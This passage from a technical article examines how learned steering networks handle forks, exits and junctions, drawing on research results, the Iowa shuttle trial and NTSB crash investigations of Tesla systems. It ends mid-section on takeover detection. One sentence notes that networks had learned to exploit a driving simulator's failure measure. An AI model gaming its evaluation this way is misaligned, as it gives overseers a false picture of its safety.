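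The example assumes that the car holds its curve for the whole 60 metres, but a real network gets a new image many times a second. Once the car has drifted to the right, its view resembles the recordings of drivers who took the exit, so the network may steer toward the exit. The car could then end up on a proper path, but only by chance and with less room left before the gore.

The network fails differently if training minimises the size of the error instead of its square, because the best single answer is then the median. If nine in ten drivers go straight on, the median is exactly 0, so the network steers correctly for going straight on but never takes the exit.

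NVIDIA's 2016 network avoided the averaging because its engineers trained it only on stretches where the driver stayed in a lane. But the averaging returns if a recording of a driver taking an exit is labelled "stayed in lane". Bojarski and colleagues found that a few mislabelled recordings in critical places could cause unexpected failures. Their labellers divided the video into lane-keeping, lane changes, splits, merges and turns. The team then compared a trained network's path with the new labels, and the most experienced labellers checked every place where the two differed greatly.

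### ALVINN's two hills

Pomerleau's *Neural Network Perception for Mobile Robot Guidance* (1992) had already described a problem with networks that represent steering as a single number. When some features in an image suggest a sharp left and others suggest a sharp right, the first lower the number and the second raise it, so the network steers straight ahead.

He compared such a network with two others that had 30 output units each, one trained to activate a single correct unit and one trained to produce the hill of activation that ALVINN used. He trained all three on 100 images of a single-lane road and tested them on 66 images from another stretch of it. The average steering error, measured as curvature, was 0.0047 for the single number, 0.0040 for the single correct unit and 0.0030 for the hill. The test included no forks, so it does not measure the averaging problem directly. The single-number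 network did worst partly because its four hidden units had all become the same detector, or its mirror image, for whether the road lay to the left or the right. NVIDIA nevertheless went back to a single number in 2016.

A row of output units can represent two steering directions at once. When the van reached a fork, ALVINN's output had two peaks, one for each branch. The ordinary steering rule follows the higher peak, so it does not average the two directions, but it chooses separately for each image. If the left peak is 0.90 and the right one is 0.88, a passing shadow could reverse their order in the next image, a twenty-fifth of a second later. If the order kept changing, the steering wheel could not keep up, and the van would drive roughly between the branches.

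ALVINN therefore needed something else to choose which way to go. In *Combining artificial neural networks and symbolic processing for autonomous robot guidance*, Pomerleau, Gowdy and Thorpe (1991) joined several networks to a map and a set of rules. The system could follow a route, turn at intersections and stop at its destination. But the networks were unreliable at intersections, so the map program did all the steering there, which required a very accurate map and the van's exact position.

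In his thesis, Pomerleau used the two hills so that the van could navigate with a less precise map. A program compared the output row with the closest possible single hill. The output matched it closely on an ordinary stretch of road, but the mismatch jumped at a fork, which showed that the van had arrived there. The map then supplied a coarse instruction such as "turn right at this intersection", in which case the program steered by the right-hand hill. The van drove a 400-metre course of single-lane roads with three intersections this way.

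Three intersections are a very small test. The mismatch also rose when a network trained on single-lane roads ran on a two-lane road, so a rise alone did not prove that the van had reached a fork. The method also works only if both branches appear in the image, as they do at a fork but often don't when a side road leaves at a right angle.

### Virtual cameras

Todd Jochem, who rode with Pomerleau on the 1995 crossing, worked on giving ALVINN views other than the one from its real camera. He used a virtual camera, which is software that calculates what a camera would see from a different position or direction, based on the real image and a geometric model of the scene. ALVINN's training had used a similar calculation to simulate steering errors, but Jochem used it while the van was driving.

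*Vision Guided Lane Transition* (Jochem, Pomerleau and Thorpe, 1995) describes three ways to change lanes. The simplest switches between two ALVINN networks, one trained to drive in the right lane and the other in the left. If the van is in the right lane when the left-lane network takes over, the network will steer left, as if correcting a van that was badly off course. However, ALVINN's usual training images showed the van at most 1.75 metres out of position, and a motorway lane is about 3.7 metres wide, so the left-lane network might start from a view it had never learned to correct.

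The other two methods move virtual cameras. For example, the software can place a virtual camera in the next lane, let ALVINN find the centre of that lane, and steer the van to that point. If the point is 60 metres ahead and 3.7 metres to one side, the van follows a curve with a radius of about 490 metres. The network never receives an unfamiliar view, because the virtual camera is already where the van will be.

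To find a side road, the software can point a virtual camera at where the road might be and feed the image to ALVINN. A single clear peak in the output suggests a road, while an output with no clear peak suggests a field or a hedge. Jochem, Pomerleau and Thorpe (1995), in *Vision-Based Neural Network Road and Intersection Detection and Traversal*, used this method to detect roads and cross simple intersections.

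A virtual camera can only rearrange what the real camera has recorded, so it cannot by itself show the road round a corner. Jochem, Pomerleau and Thorpe (1996), in *Vision Based Intersection Navigation*, therefore also controlled the real camera to bring the relevant parts of the intersection into view. Jochem (1996), in *Vision Based Tactical Driving*, extended the approach to entrance and exit ramps and to avoiding obstacles, but for junctions claimed only "basic road intersections".

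Dickmanns' group in Munich arrived at similar requirements without a steering network. According to Dyna-Vision, turning off onto an unknown crossroad needed cameras with two different focal lengths, control over where they pointed, and an estimate of the distance to the crossing. The manoeuvre was so complex that the group first worked on it in a simulator. Distance matters much more here than in lane-keeping. A car that starts a turn with a 10-metre radius 2 metres too late ends up 2 metres too far across the new road. On a motorway bend with a 1,000-metre radius, the same delay puts the car only about 12 cm off its path after 60 metres.

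These methods let ALVINN find and follow a second road, but they did not determine which road it should take or whether another vehicle had priority.

### Giving the network a route

Early PilotNet steered on local roads as well as motorways, but a person had to intervene at intersections because, as Bojarski and colleagues explain, it could not plan a route or start a turn. *Multimodal End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2019) criticises a series of steering networks for the same limitation. None of them accepted an instruction such as "turn left at the next intersection" from a route planner or passenger. A better camera would not have solved this, because images of the road do not show which destination the passenger has chosen.

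Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2018) proposed a solution in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning*. Each training example adds a command c to the image x and the driver's action a. The command is to follow the road or, at the next intersection, to turn left, turn right or go straight. Training now minimises the sum of (f(x, c) − a)². In the motorway example, the network learns a curvature of 0 for one command and 0.0025 for the other, and its error can fall to zero for both.

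They compared two designs. One feeds the command into the network as extra numbers beside the image. The other has a separate final section, or branch, for each command, and the command switches the right branch on. The branched network cannot learn to ignore the command, as a network with a few extra input numbers might. In the CARLA driving simulator, the networks reached their destinations on these shares of trips:

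| Design | Town used for training | New town |
|---|---|---|
| No command | 20% | 26% |
| Command as an extra input | 78% | 52% |
| Separate branch for each command | 88% | 64% |

The network without commands sometimes took the right turns by chance and arrived. The branched network, which was told which way to turn, did much better in both towns, which shows that much of the difficulty came from not having a destination. It still failed on more than a third of trips in the new town, where the streets were unfamiliar.

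Later networks used the same kind of input. *Multi-modal Sensor Fusion-Based Deep Neural Network for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2020) presents one that takes a navigation direction and data from several sensors. It outputs steering and speed commands and labels the parts of the scene. A conventional controller then converts the speed command into throttle and brake.

A command solves only part of the problem. "Turn left at the next intersection" contains no distance, as *Multimodal End-to-End Autonomous Driving* points out, so the network has to recognise the right place by itself. If two side roads are 40 metres apart, a car at 50 km/h travels between them in less than three seconds, and a command that arrives slightly early sends it down the wrong one.

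Even a network that is told which way to turn can average drivers' different responses to the same situation. Suppose drivers turning left meet an oncoming car at a distance where half of them wait and half go ahead at 20 km/h. The command is the same and the view is similar in both cases, so a network that minimises squared error would learn a speed of 10 km/h and creep into the path of the oncoming car.

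### PilotNet's seven paths

By 2020, PilotNet calculated seven trajectories for every image, and a separate navigation system chose among them. One stayed in the lane. Two covered the first and second halves of a change to the left lane, and two more did the same for the right lane. The remaining two took the left or right branch where the road split, for example at an exit.

Dividing a lane change in half removes an ambiguity. When a car straddles a line, the image does not show whether it is changing lanes to the left or to the right. The navigation system tracks which manoeuvre is in progress and can select the matching path.

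In the network built by Bojarski and colleagues, the layers that process the image run once for all seven paths, and only the last four layers exist in several copies. Each copy receives a fixed set of numbers that stands for one manoeuvre. In training, these numbers came from labels that people had given the recordings. A display in the car showed all seven paths, so the safety driver could see the path the car would take at an exit before the navigation system selected it.

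PilotNet avoids the averaging as conditional imitation learning does, because drivers who leave and drivers who carry on train different outputs. But the navigation system has to choose the correct output at the right time. PilotNet produces a "split right" path for every image, including images of roads with no exit. It learned that manoeuvre only from real splits, so the path is unlikely to be reliable anywhere else.

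None of the seven paths is a turn at a junction, although the labellers had marked turns and the design allowed for more manoeuvres. It is also hard to judge how well the split paths worked, because the group left splits and merges out of its figures for mean distance between failures on the road, and its simulator could take an exit only if the driver of the recording car had taken it.

### An exit a few pixels wide

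Even a network given the right command must detect the exit in time. Early versions of PilotNet shrank the relevant part of each camera image to 209 by 65 pixels, or about 4 pixels per degree horizontally and 6 vertically. At this resolution, the full moon would be 2 pixels wide, and an off-ramp ahead was barely visible. The network's path sometimes swerved just before the ramp.

Perspective makes the far part of the road especially small in the image. From a camera 1.5 metres above a flat road, the surface 50 metres ahead appears 1.7 degrees below the horizon and the surface 100 metres ahead appears 0.9 degrees below it. At PilotNet's resolution, the road between those distances therefore fits into about five rows of pixels. At 100 km/h, the car reaches the start of that stretch in 1.8 seconds and the end in 3.6 seconds.

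Bojarski and colleagues increased the resolution only where the road is far away, because increasing it five times in each direction across the whole image would have required 25 times as much computation. In their multi-resolution image, each pixel is the average of a small area of the original picture, and these areas shrink from the bottom of the image towards the horizon. At the top, the vertical resolution is eight times higher and the horizontal resolution twice as high, while at the bottom both are unchanged. The new image measures 209 by 113 pixels and requires only 70 per cent more computation, roughly in line with the increase in the number of pixels.

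With these settings, the stretch from 50 to 100 metres ahead takes up about 14 rows instead of five. Distant parts of the road look stretched, but the network still learns to convert the image into a path.

In the simulator, the mean distance between failures rose by about 50 per cent. This is limited evidence about exits, because the measure excluded them and networks had learned to exploit that simulator. The test car provided better evidence. It drove smoothly at splits with the new images but swerved with the old ones. The group did not publish a count of those splits.

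Doubling the resolution at the top of the image while keeping 209 pixels in each row narrowed the view, so the top of the new image covers only about half the width that it did before. This hardly matters for an exit, because the ramp begins almost straight ahead, but it matters more at a junction, where the relevant traffic comes from the side.

### What a junction adds

Suppose a car is waiting to cross a main road and needs to see vehicles up to three seconds away. A vehicle three seconds away at 50 km/h is 42 metres down the road. If its lane is 6 metres in front of the waiting car's camera, it appears 82 degrees from straight ahead. PilotNet's image reached only 26.5 degrees to each side, even before the group narrowed its upper part. NVIDIA's recording cars carried 12 cameras, but PilotNet drove with only the forward-facing one.

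PilotNet's input image ended at the horizon, since the sky has little to do with following a lane. On level ground, everything higher than the camera appears above the horizon, so traffic lights, which hang well above PilotNet's camera, did not appear in the image. Its first full-sized test car left the speed to adaptive cruise control, which reacts to the car in front but not to red lights.

Cameras all round the car, as in Tesla's current system, remove these blind spots. But a network can detect a traffic light without recognising its colour, as happened in the simulated takeover experiments of 2025. Running a red light need not increase a lane-keeping network's steering error, because the lane continues straight through the junction. For the network to learn to respond to the colour, its training data has to include enough examples of the driver braking.

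Right of way can depend on earlier events that the current camera image doesn't show. At an American all-way stop, the driver who arrives first goes first. A network that takes in the last two seconds of video, as openpilot's does, has no record of who arrived first if both cars have been waiting for three seconds. Human drivers also settle who goes first by edging forward or waving. A network trained to imitate them may copy the edging forward without responding to how the other driver reacts.

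The network has to learn all of this from a small part of the training data. For its final tests of the multi-resolution image, NVIDIA's group trained on 260 hours of driving. If the drivers had taken two exits an hour, at five seconds each, the set would contain 520 exits lasting about 43 minutes in total, or 0.3 per cent of the driving. A network that handled every exit badly would still have a very low average error.

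Engineers can show the network those 43 minutes more often, but this repeats the same 520 exits without adding new ones. Lane markings look much alike across motorways, whereas exits differ in length, curvature and signs, and junctions differ even more. Image warping, which easily produces examples of recovery within a lane, does not help much either, because it can show a junction from half a metre further left but cannot add a cyclist or change who has priority.

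### Several possible paths in current models

A current model can represent several answers without a separate label for each manoeuvre. In one common method, the network outputs several candidate paths, each with a probability. Training corrects only the candidate closest to the human driver's path and raises its probability. In the motorway example, one candidate would settle on the straight path and another on the 400-metre curve, each with a probability of one half. NVIDIA's Alpamayo gets a similar result by starting from random noise, since different noise can lead to different paths.

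This solves the averaging problem, and it also works where nobody could write a command in advance, such as when the car must either pass a parked van on the left or wait behind it. But the probabilities describe what drivers in general did at that place. If nine in ten stayed on the motorway, a car that always takes the most probable path will never leave it, and a car that chooses at random will leave it on one trip in ten, whatever its destination, so the model still needs a route. It also has to keep to its choice from one image to the next, or it will have the trouble ALVINN had with two hills of nearly equal height.

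A path that looks good can still fail once other vehicles react to it, so researchers test these models in closed loop, where the model's own actions determine what it sees next. Bench2Drive, which Jia, Yang and colleagues introduced in 2024, does this on 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator, each built around one difficult situation. It measures success rates separately for different skills. The merging category includes motorway exits, joining traffic and turning at junctions.

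Two vision-language models published in 2025, *ORION* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues) and *SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues), show how uneven the skills were.

| Skill | *ORION* | *SimLingo* |
|---|---|---|
| Merging, including exits and turns | 25% | 54% |
| Giving way | 30% | 53% |
| Overtaking | 71% | 57% |
| Traffic signs and signals | 69% | 82% |
| Emergency braking | 78% | 88% |

Both models did worst at merging and giving way, where the car has to choose a path and time its movements around other vehicles. They did best at emergency braking, where the right response is nearly always the same. The result for giving way is based on only a few routes, but merging makes up more than a third of the benchmark. *SimLingo*'s success rate at merging was more than twice *ORION*'s, so models were improving quickly at it even within one year.

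These were research models trained in simulation, and their scores do not carry over to the commercial systems of 2026, which are trained on far more driving. Tesla's FSD took every exit on several reported drives across the United States, but those drives were mostly on motorways and so included few junctions for their length. The simulator's traffic also follows fixed rules, whereas a human driver at a real junction may give way out of courtesy, making up for a badly timed turn, or may fail to give way when required.

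## What trials and crash investigations show at ramps and junctions

A simulator can repeat the same merge or turn thousands of times. The nearest equivalent on real roads is a trial in which one vehicle repeatedly drives the same route and someone records the reason for every takeover. The University of Iowa ran such a trial from November 2021 to May 2023. Crash investigations show what happens when nobody takes over in time, which the trial cannot show.

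### Eighty drives around rural Iowa

The Iowa vehicle was a small Ford Transit bus. Mason, Carney and Gaspar (2022), in *Autonomous Shuttle Operating on Highways and Gravel Roads in Rural America*, describe a 90-minute loop of about 48 miles from Iowa City through several small towns. The route includes a divided highway with ramps, two-lane highways, town streets and a gravel road. A safety driver sat at the wheel, a co-pilot recorded the takeovers, and most of the passengers were over 65. The team completed 80 drives in six phases and let the automation handle more of the route as the phases went on.

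The bus ran Apollo, an open-source driving program that follows a lane drawn in advance on a detailed map and uses satellite positioning to locate the vehicle on it. Learned models helped to detect other road users and predict their movements, but engineers tuned the steering controller by hand, and no network learned to steer by copying a driver. The map also contained the route, so the software did not have to infer whether to take an exit. The trial therefore did not test networks that average two correct paths, but it shows how much difficulty remains even when the correct path is specified in advance.

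| Phase | Roads added | Share of distance automated | Takeovers by choice, per drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2021) | Divided highway | 58% | not compared here |
| 2 (early 2022) | Two-lane highways, ramps | 58% | 9.5 |
| 3 (summer 2022) | Town streets, traffic lights | 93% | 18 |
| 6 (spring 2023) | Parking areas | over 98% | 13 |

The share in phase 2 is an average over 17 drives that varied widely. On nine of them the bus drove itself for 69 to 75 per cent of the distance. On the other eight it did so for 27 to 53 per cent, mainly because the software kept losing its planned path in the town of Kalona and the safety driver had to drive much of the rest by hand.

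Between phases 2 and 3, the automated share and the number of takeovers both rose steeply. In phase 2 the driver often took over at the edge of a town and drove all the way through it, which counted as a single takeover. In phase 3 the bus tried to drive through the towns itself and needed help at one junction after another. Even in the final phase, when the vehicle drove itself for more than 98 per cent of the distance, Carney's *Phase 6 (Parking Areas/Full Route) Evaluation Report* records 259 takeovers in 20 drives, or one every 3.7 miles.

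The mileage figures do not list ramps as a separate road type, but merges onto the highway were counted separately. Carney (2024), in *Phase 2 (Two Lane Undivided Highway and On- and Off-ramps) Evaluation Report*, reports that the bus's automation completed the merge on 12 of 17 drives. It usually merged more abruptly than a person would, steering and accelerating sharply where the lanes joined. The result also depended on who was supervising. One safety driver let the bus merge on five of six drives. Another, who had said they were uncomfortable with the automation on highways, let it merge on three of five. The count therefore reflects both the system's ability to merge and the driver's willingness to let it.

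At the far end of the highway stretch, the bus left by an off-ramp and had to turn left at a stop sign. The results for this turn and several other junctions show where the software improved:

| Manoeuvre | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Phase 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn at the end of the off-ramp | 9 of 18 | 12 of 13 | 16 of 20 |
| Straight on at the four-way stop in Hills | 2 of 18 | 11 of 13 | 19 of 20 |
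| Right turn onto Highway 1 from Sharon Center Road | 2 of 18 | 9 of 14 | 13 of 20 |
| Left turn onto Highway 22 | 2 of 18 | 3 of 13 | 10 of 20 |

The four-way stop became almost routine, although it had caused some awkward moments in phase 2. The bus would creep forward, then stop again. Other drivers thought it was giving way and entered the junction, often just as the bus began to move.

The two turns onto the highways stayed difficult because traffic there travels at 55 mph and does not have to stop. Carney's *Phase 3 (Urban Driving – Roads through Cities and Towns) Evaluation Report* attributes this to the lidar's limited range. If the bus needs six seconds to complete its turn, it has to detect a car almost 150 metres away. It sometimes detected one too late, which choosing a better path would not fix.

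The bus also handled traffic lights better when going straight than when turning. In the final phase, it drove straight on at lights in automated mode 363 times out of 380 (96 per cent), but completed only 99 of 140 turns at lights (71 per cent). In some of the failures, the software misread the signal and may have been detecting the light for a neighbouring lane. A few times, the bus began to move on red or failed to stop for it.

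Junctions and traffic lights accounted for 37 per cent of the takeovers in that phase. The largest group, 52 of the 259, were turns where other vehicles were approaching and the safety driver judged it unsafe to let the bus continue. Another 32 were lane changes that the driver considered unsafe, out of 80 that the route required. Phases 2, 3 and 6 produced no crashes, so nobody knows how many of those 52 turns would have ended in one without a takeover.

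Two failures on ordinary stretches of highway show the risk of steering by a map and a satellite signal. In phase 2, the satellite receiver restarted during a drive. The bus gave no warning, failed to follow a curve and began to leave the road. Afterwards, the driver could switch the automation back on even though it was no longer planning a path. The team then added alarms. In the final phase, a degraded position signal made the bus drift right until its wheels hit the rumble strip. A separate camera on board was measuring the painted lines correctly the whole time, but the steering relied on the map and the satellite signal.

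Drivers of ordinary cars describe trouble in similar places. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) reports on interviews with Tesla users. One driver said the system had disengaged near off-ramps "where it just doesn't understand that the lane is diverting". Another stopped using the system for the rest of a trip after it wrongly took a motorway exit. Such interviews show what kinds of failure occur but not how common they are.

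### Mountain View: a lane that divides

On 23 March 2018 a Tesla Model X was heading south on Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, on Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 motorway system. It was approaching a left-hand ramp to another highway, in the lane that continues along Highway 101. The car moved left into the gore area between the highway and the ramp and hit the end of a concrete barrier, and the driver died.

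The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is a federal agency that investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them. It reconstructed the last minutes from the car's data and found that Autopilot had been on continuously for almost 19 minutes.

| Before impact | What the data showed |
|---|---|
| Over 15 minutes | The last of three alerts to put hands on the wheel |
| Final 60 seconds | Hands detected on the wheel for 34 seconds in total |
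| 8 seconds | The Tesla follows another car at about 65 mph |
| 7 seconds | It begins to steer left |
| 6 seconds | From here on, no hands detected on the wheel |
| 4 seconds | It is no longer following the other car |
| 3 seconds | It begins to accelerate from 62 mph |
| 0 | Impact at 70.8 mph, without braking or evasive steering |

The car accelerated because the driver had set the cruise control to 75 mph, and only the traffic in front had kept it below that speed. Once the car left its lane, it had no vehicle ahead to follow, so the cruise control began to return to its set speed. Each function worked as its designers intended given its input, but together they drove the car faster towards a wall.

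In its final report of February 2020, the NTSB attributed the car's steering into the gore area to limitations in the camera software that was supposed to keep it in its lane. A gore area can mislead such software because, like a lane, it has a painted line on either side. A network that averages "stay" and "leave" would have put the car in the same place, but for a different reason. As far as Tesla has described the Autopilot of that period, neural networks picked out lane lines and vehicles in the images, and the lines were turned into steering by conventional code rather than by a network trained to imitate drivers.

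The driver was probably playing a game on a phone. The NTSB concluded that the driver did not respond because of this distraction and overreliance on Autopilot, and that Tesla's monitoring of driver engagement had been ineffective. The barrier's crash cushion had not been repaired since another collision damaged it 11 days earlier, which made the injuries worse.

At 65 mph, a car travels about 200 metres in seven seconds. An attentive driver could have corrected the steering within that distance, and this one evidently had before. The investigators learned of earlier trips on which the car had steered towards the same barrier and the driver had brought it back. Those trips make a strong case for counting interventions by location, because the count would have revealed a place where the system repeatedly went wrong, even though the driver corrected it each time.

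### Key Largo: a lane that ends

One night in April 2019, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot reached a T-junction, where its lane ended, at about 62 mph near Key Largo, Florida. It passed a stop sign and a flashing red light, crossed the other road and struck a parked vehicle. The crash killed a 22-year-old woman standing beside the parked vehicle and badly injured her boyfriend.

The driver had dropped a phone and was reaching for it with a foot on the accelerator. According to evidence in the later court case, pressing the accelerator overrode the cruise control, which the driver had set to 45 mph, but left Autopilot's steering on. The driver was therefore controlling the speed without looking at the road, while the software steered along a lane that was about to end.

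If the driver had not pressed the accelerator, the car would have arrived more slowly, but a human would still have had to stop it because Autopilot did not respond to stop signs in 2019. The Straits Times' *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* reports that Tesla still distinguishes Autopilot, which steers, accelerates and brakes within a lane, from FSD, which also obeys traffic signals. As in the Mountain View crash, the learned part of Autopilot was mainly the part that interpreted camera images.

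On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned two thirds of the blame to the driver and one third to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla argued that no car in 2019 would have prevented the crash and asked the judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. The judge refused in February 2026, leaving Tesla to pursue an appeal.

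The jury had to decide whether Tesla's design and warnings were partly responsible for the crash, even though the driver had plainly misused the car. It could accept everything Tesla said about the accelerator and still find that the company should have restricted Autopilot to the roads it suited, or done more to keep drivers attentive. The verdict is therefore not a technical finding that Autopilot caused the crash.

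### Sharing control through the accelerator

Pressing the accelerator switched off all the automation in the Iowa bus, but in a Tesla it can override the system's speed while leaving the automated steering on. This partial override is an intervention but not a disengagement. It is useful, for example, when the car hesitates at a junction with traffic behind it and the driver wants to speed it up without also taking over the steering.

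How sharply a car can turn depends on its speed. On dry asphalt, a car can corner at roughly 8 metres per second squared before its tyres slide. Its maximum speed on a curve with a radius of r metres is therefore √(8r) metres per second, which is about 9 metres per second, or 20 mph, for a street corner with a 10-metre radius. At 70 mph the same car needs a curve with a radius of more than 120 metres. A driver who floors the accelerator before a corner therefore also limits which turns the car can make, whether or not the software is still steering.

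*Saratoga, California Tesla Crash Investigation Closed* summarises the NTSB's findings on an August 2020 crash in which control passed back and forth between driver and car within seconds. The 75-year-old driver was using Autopilot on a motorway while pressing the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. The car could not detect hands on the wheel, so it issued several alerts and warned that Autopilot would disengage. The car was travelling at 72 mph as it approached a minivan, and its automatic emergency brake slowed it to about 53 mph within a second and a half, even though the driver was pressing the accelerator harder.

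The emergency brake slowed the car only briefly. With Autopilot off, the car sped up again, hit the minivan and continued onto an exit ramp at 110 mph. It covered more than 400 metres of ramp without braking, ran a red light at the end and struck a pickup truck. Both people in the Tesla died. No automated function was controlling the speed or steering by then, so the crash at the junction provides little evidence about Autopilot's ability to handle ramps. Someone using a crash database that records only whether a system was on shortly beforehand could easily conclude otherwise.

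The most recent case involved FSD and happened in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a Tesla Model 3 was travelling along a residential street with a 30 mph limit. The street ends at a junction where drivers have to turn right. The driver had engaged FSD but overrode it by fully pressing the accelerator. The car went straight through the junction at more than 70 mph and into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside.

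Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy had given the same explanation days after the crash, and the recovered data support it, but they do not explain why the driver pressed the pedal. Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* reports that the driver described passing out after switching FSD on, that the car's brake was never applied in the final minutes, and that prosecutors have since brought a manslaughter charge. Engadget also writes that the acceleration "disabled" FSD, but the NTSB's word is "overrode". If FSD was disabled, only the driver was steering, whereas if it was overridden, the software may still have been steering towards a turn the car was going too fast to make. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

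Pressing the accelerator normally reflects what an attentive driver wants. In Key Largo, and in Katy if the driver's account is true, the driver pressed it while paying no attention to the road. A system that treats every press as a deliberate command cannot guard against this. However, a system that ignored the pedal could also be dangerous, for example when a driver needs to get clear of a junction.

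### FSD at lights, stop signs and railway crossings

FSD is meant to handle the places where Autopilot's task ends, so complaints about it have mainly concerned junctions. In February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with what was then called FSD Beta, after NHTSA raised concerns. According to the recall notice, a car might drive straight on from a turn-only lane, pass a stop sign without stopping completely, enter a junction on a steady yellow light without due caution, or respond too slowly to changes in the speed limit. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but sent the cars a software update.

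At that time FSD still used programmed rules for much of its planning. Tesla moved to an end-to-end network with version 12, released to customers in 2024. Engineers can correct a programmed rule about yellow lights by editing it, but to correct a learned driving policy, they generally have to change the training and then check that nothing else got worse.

Complaints continued after the change. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation, numbered PE25012, into about 2.9 million Teslas, citing 58 incidents in which cars using FSD had reportedly broken traffic laws. The agency grouped the incidents into two main kinds. Some cars drove through red lights, and six of these cases ended in a crash. Others entered oncoming lanes or tried to turn the wrong way onto a road. Associated Press' *Fed probe suggests Tesla’s self-driving feature wasn’t to blame in crash* (2026) reports that the 58 incidents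 led to more than a dozen crashes and fires and nearly two dozen injuries.

Several of the red-light reports came from one junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA noted that Tesla had since acted to fix the problem there. When a fault recurs at one junction, something about the layout, the signals or the map is probably causing it, and other junctions may share that feature. Fixing the problem at Joppa was sensible, but it doesn't show how many other junctions could cause the same fault.

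By December 2025 NHTSA had counted 80 incidents in PE25012, its traffic-law inquiry, up from 58, and it later gave Tesla more time to answer its questions. The inquiry began as a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of an NHTSA defect investigation. The next stage is an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall. NHTSA moved its separate inquiry into FSD and poor visibility to that stage in spring 2026. The Associated Press listed the traffic-law inquiry in July 2026 without any outcome. An open investigation does not prove a defect, and the increase in incidents may partly reflect publicity, since people are more likely to complain once they hear that a regulator is interested.

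At a railway crossing, the train cannot stop for a car. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*, reports on a video that the motoring journalist Lei Xing posted in August 2026. Xing's Tesla approached a crossing at 9 mph with FSD on, while the warning lights flashed and a train sounded its horn. The car slowed but then moved to cross, and Xing braked. It was running version 14.3.7, the newest at the time. In its notes for version 14.3, Tesla had promised better handling of unusual objects that extend into the car's path, which could include a lowered barrier.

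Lambert's outlet, Electrek, had documented at least two similar cases earlier that year. Three cases cannot establish a rate, especially since people rarely publish videos of cars that stop properly, but they show that the failure persisted through several updates.

### Gaps in the crash records

The public American crash records are not enough to establish whether cars using driver-assistance systems crash more often per mile at junctions than on open motorway. Carmakers must report certain crashes to NHTSA if a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. At 70 mph a car travels more than 900 metres in that time, so the system may have been off well before the car reached the ramp or junction where it crashed.

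*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) sorts the crash reports from 2021 to 2025 by type of road. Motorways account for 31 per cent, streets for 25 per cent and intersections for 18 per cent, while the type is unknown in 22 per cent. Counting only vehicles that were moving before the crash raises the share at intersections to 35 per cent. The data combine driver-assistance systems with driverless taxis, which drive mostly in cities.

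Even a perfect crash count would not show how dangerous intersections are without the distance driven there under automation. Suppose 18 per cent of crashes happen at intersections. If cars cover 5 per cent of their automated distance there, intersections are 3.6 times as dangerous per mile as the average road, but if they cover 30 per cent, intersections are safer than average. No public source gives the share of Autopilot or FSD distance driven at intersections, and Tesla does not publish independently auditable mileage for these systems, according to Artvoice's *Tesla Autopilot Hits A Record 207 Crashes In A Single Month*.

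*Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) counts 236 reported Tesla crashes for July 2026, the highest monthly total yet, including four fatal ones. Tesla's fleet and the use of its software have also grown, so the monthly total can rise while the crash rate per mile falls.

Most of the descriptions that might explain individual crashes are also missing. Artvoice reports that Tesla has blacked out the narrative in 99.9 per cent of its 3,763 reports as confidential business information, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of theirs. TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes* adds that Tesla withholds the software version and whether the system was designed for the road in question. Readers cannot tell whether a car was using Autopilot or FSD, only one of which is meant to stop at red lights. The same problem affects three more fatal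 crashes that Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported in November in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

Full investigations like the one in Mountain View fill this gap for single crashes, but they are rare. The Associated Press counts 46 special NHTSA investigations of Tesla's driver-assistance technology in a decade. Tesla reported more than four times as many crashes for July 2026 alone. Investigators also choose severe or puzzling cases, so the crashes the public knows most about are unlikely to be typical.

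## How a system detects that the driver should take over

A steering network outputs a command for any image it receives. ALVINN multiplied 960 brightness values by its weights and added up the results, which it could do for a picture of a hedge as well as for a picture of a road. Training does not change this, because every example is labeled with a steering direction, never with "unknown". The problem is worst when the output is a single number because, as Pomerleau pointed out in his thesis, every value of such an output stands for a legitimate steering direction. For example, a curvature of 0.002 looks the same whether the training data contained thousands of similar roads or none.

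To call the driver in time, a system needs a separate signal of how reliable its steering is. A missed failure occurs when the driver needs to act but the detector raises no alarm. A false alarm occurs when the detector raises an alarm but the driver does not need to act. Warning time is how long the driver has to act after an alarm. A more sensitive detector misses fewer failures and often warns earlier, but it also raises more false alarms.

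### The shape of ALVINN's output

The easiest signal to obtain is the steering output itself. ALVINN's 30 output units normally formed one hill of activation, and a poor match to that shape showed that the van had reached a fork. The mismatch also rose when steering worsened for other reasons. In trials on different roads, Pomerleau found an average correlation of 0.82 between the mismatch and the steering error, which he measured as the difference in curvature between the network's choice and a person's. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no such relationship. For networks trained to activate a single correct unit instead of a hill, the correlation was only about 0.3.

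When the camera signal disappeared on a single-lane road, ALVINN could use the mismatch to switch from a network that used the video camera to one that used a laser scanner.

However, the output can form a well-shaped hill even when the road differs from those used in training. Pomerleau trained a network on artificial two-lane roads with unbroken lines and then tested it on an image with a long gap in the right-hand line. The output was slightly closer to the ideal shape than for a normal image. Steering straight on was a sensible response, but the gap could have been the start of an exit ramp, and the output did not indicate that possibility.

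### Redrawing the road

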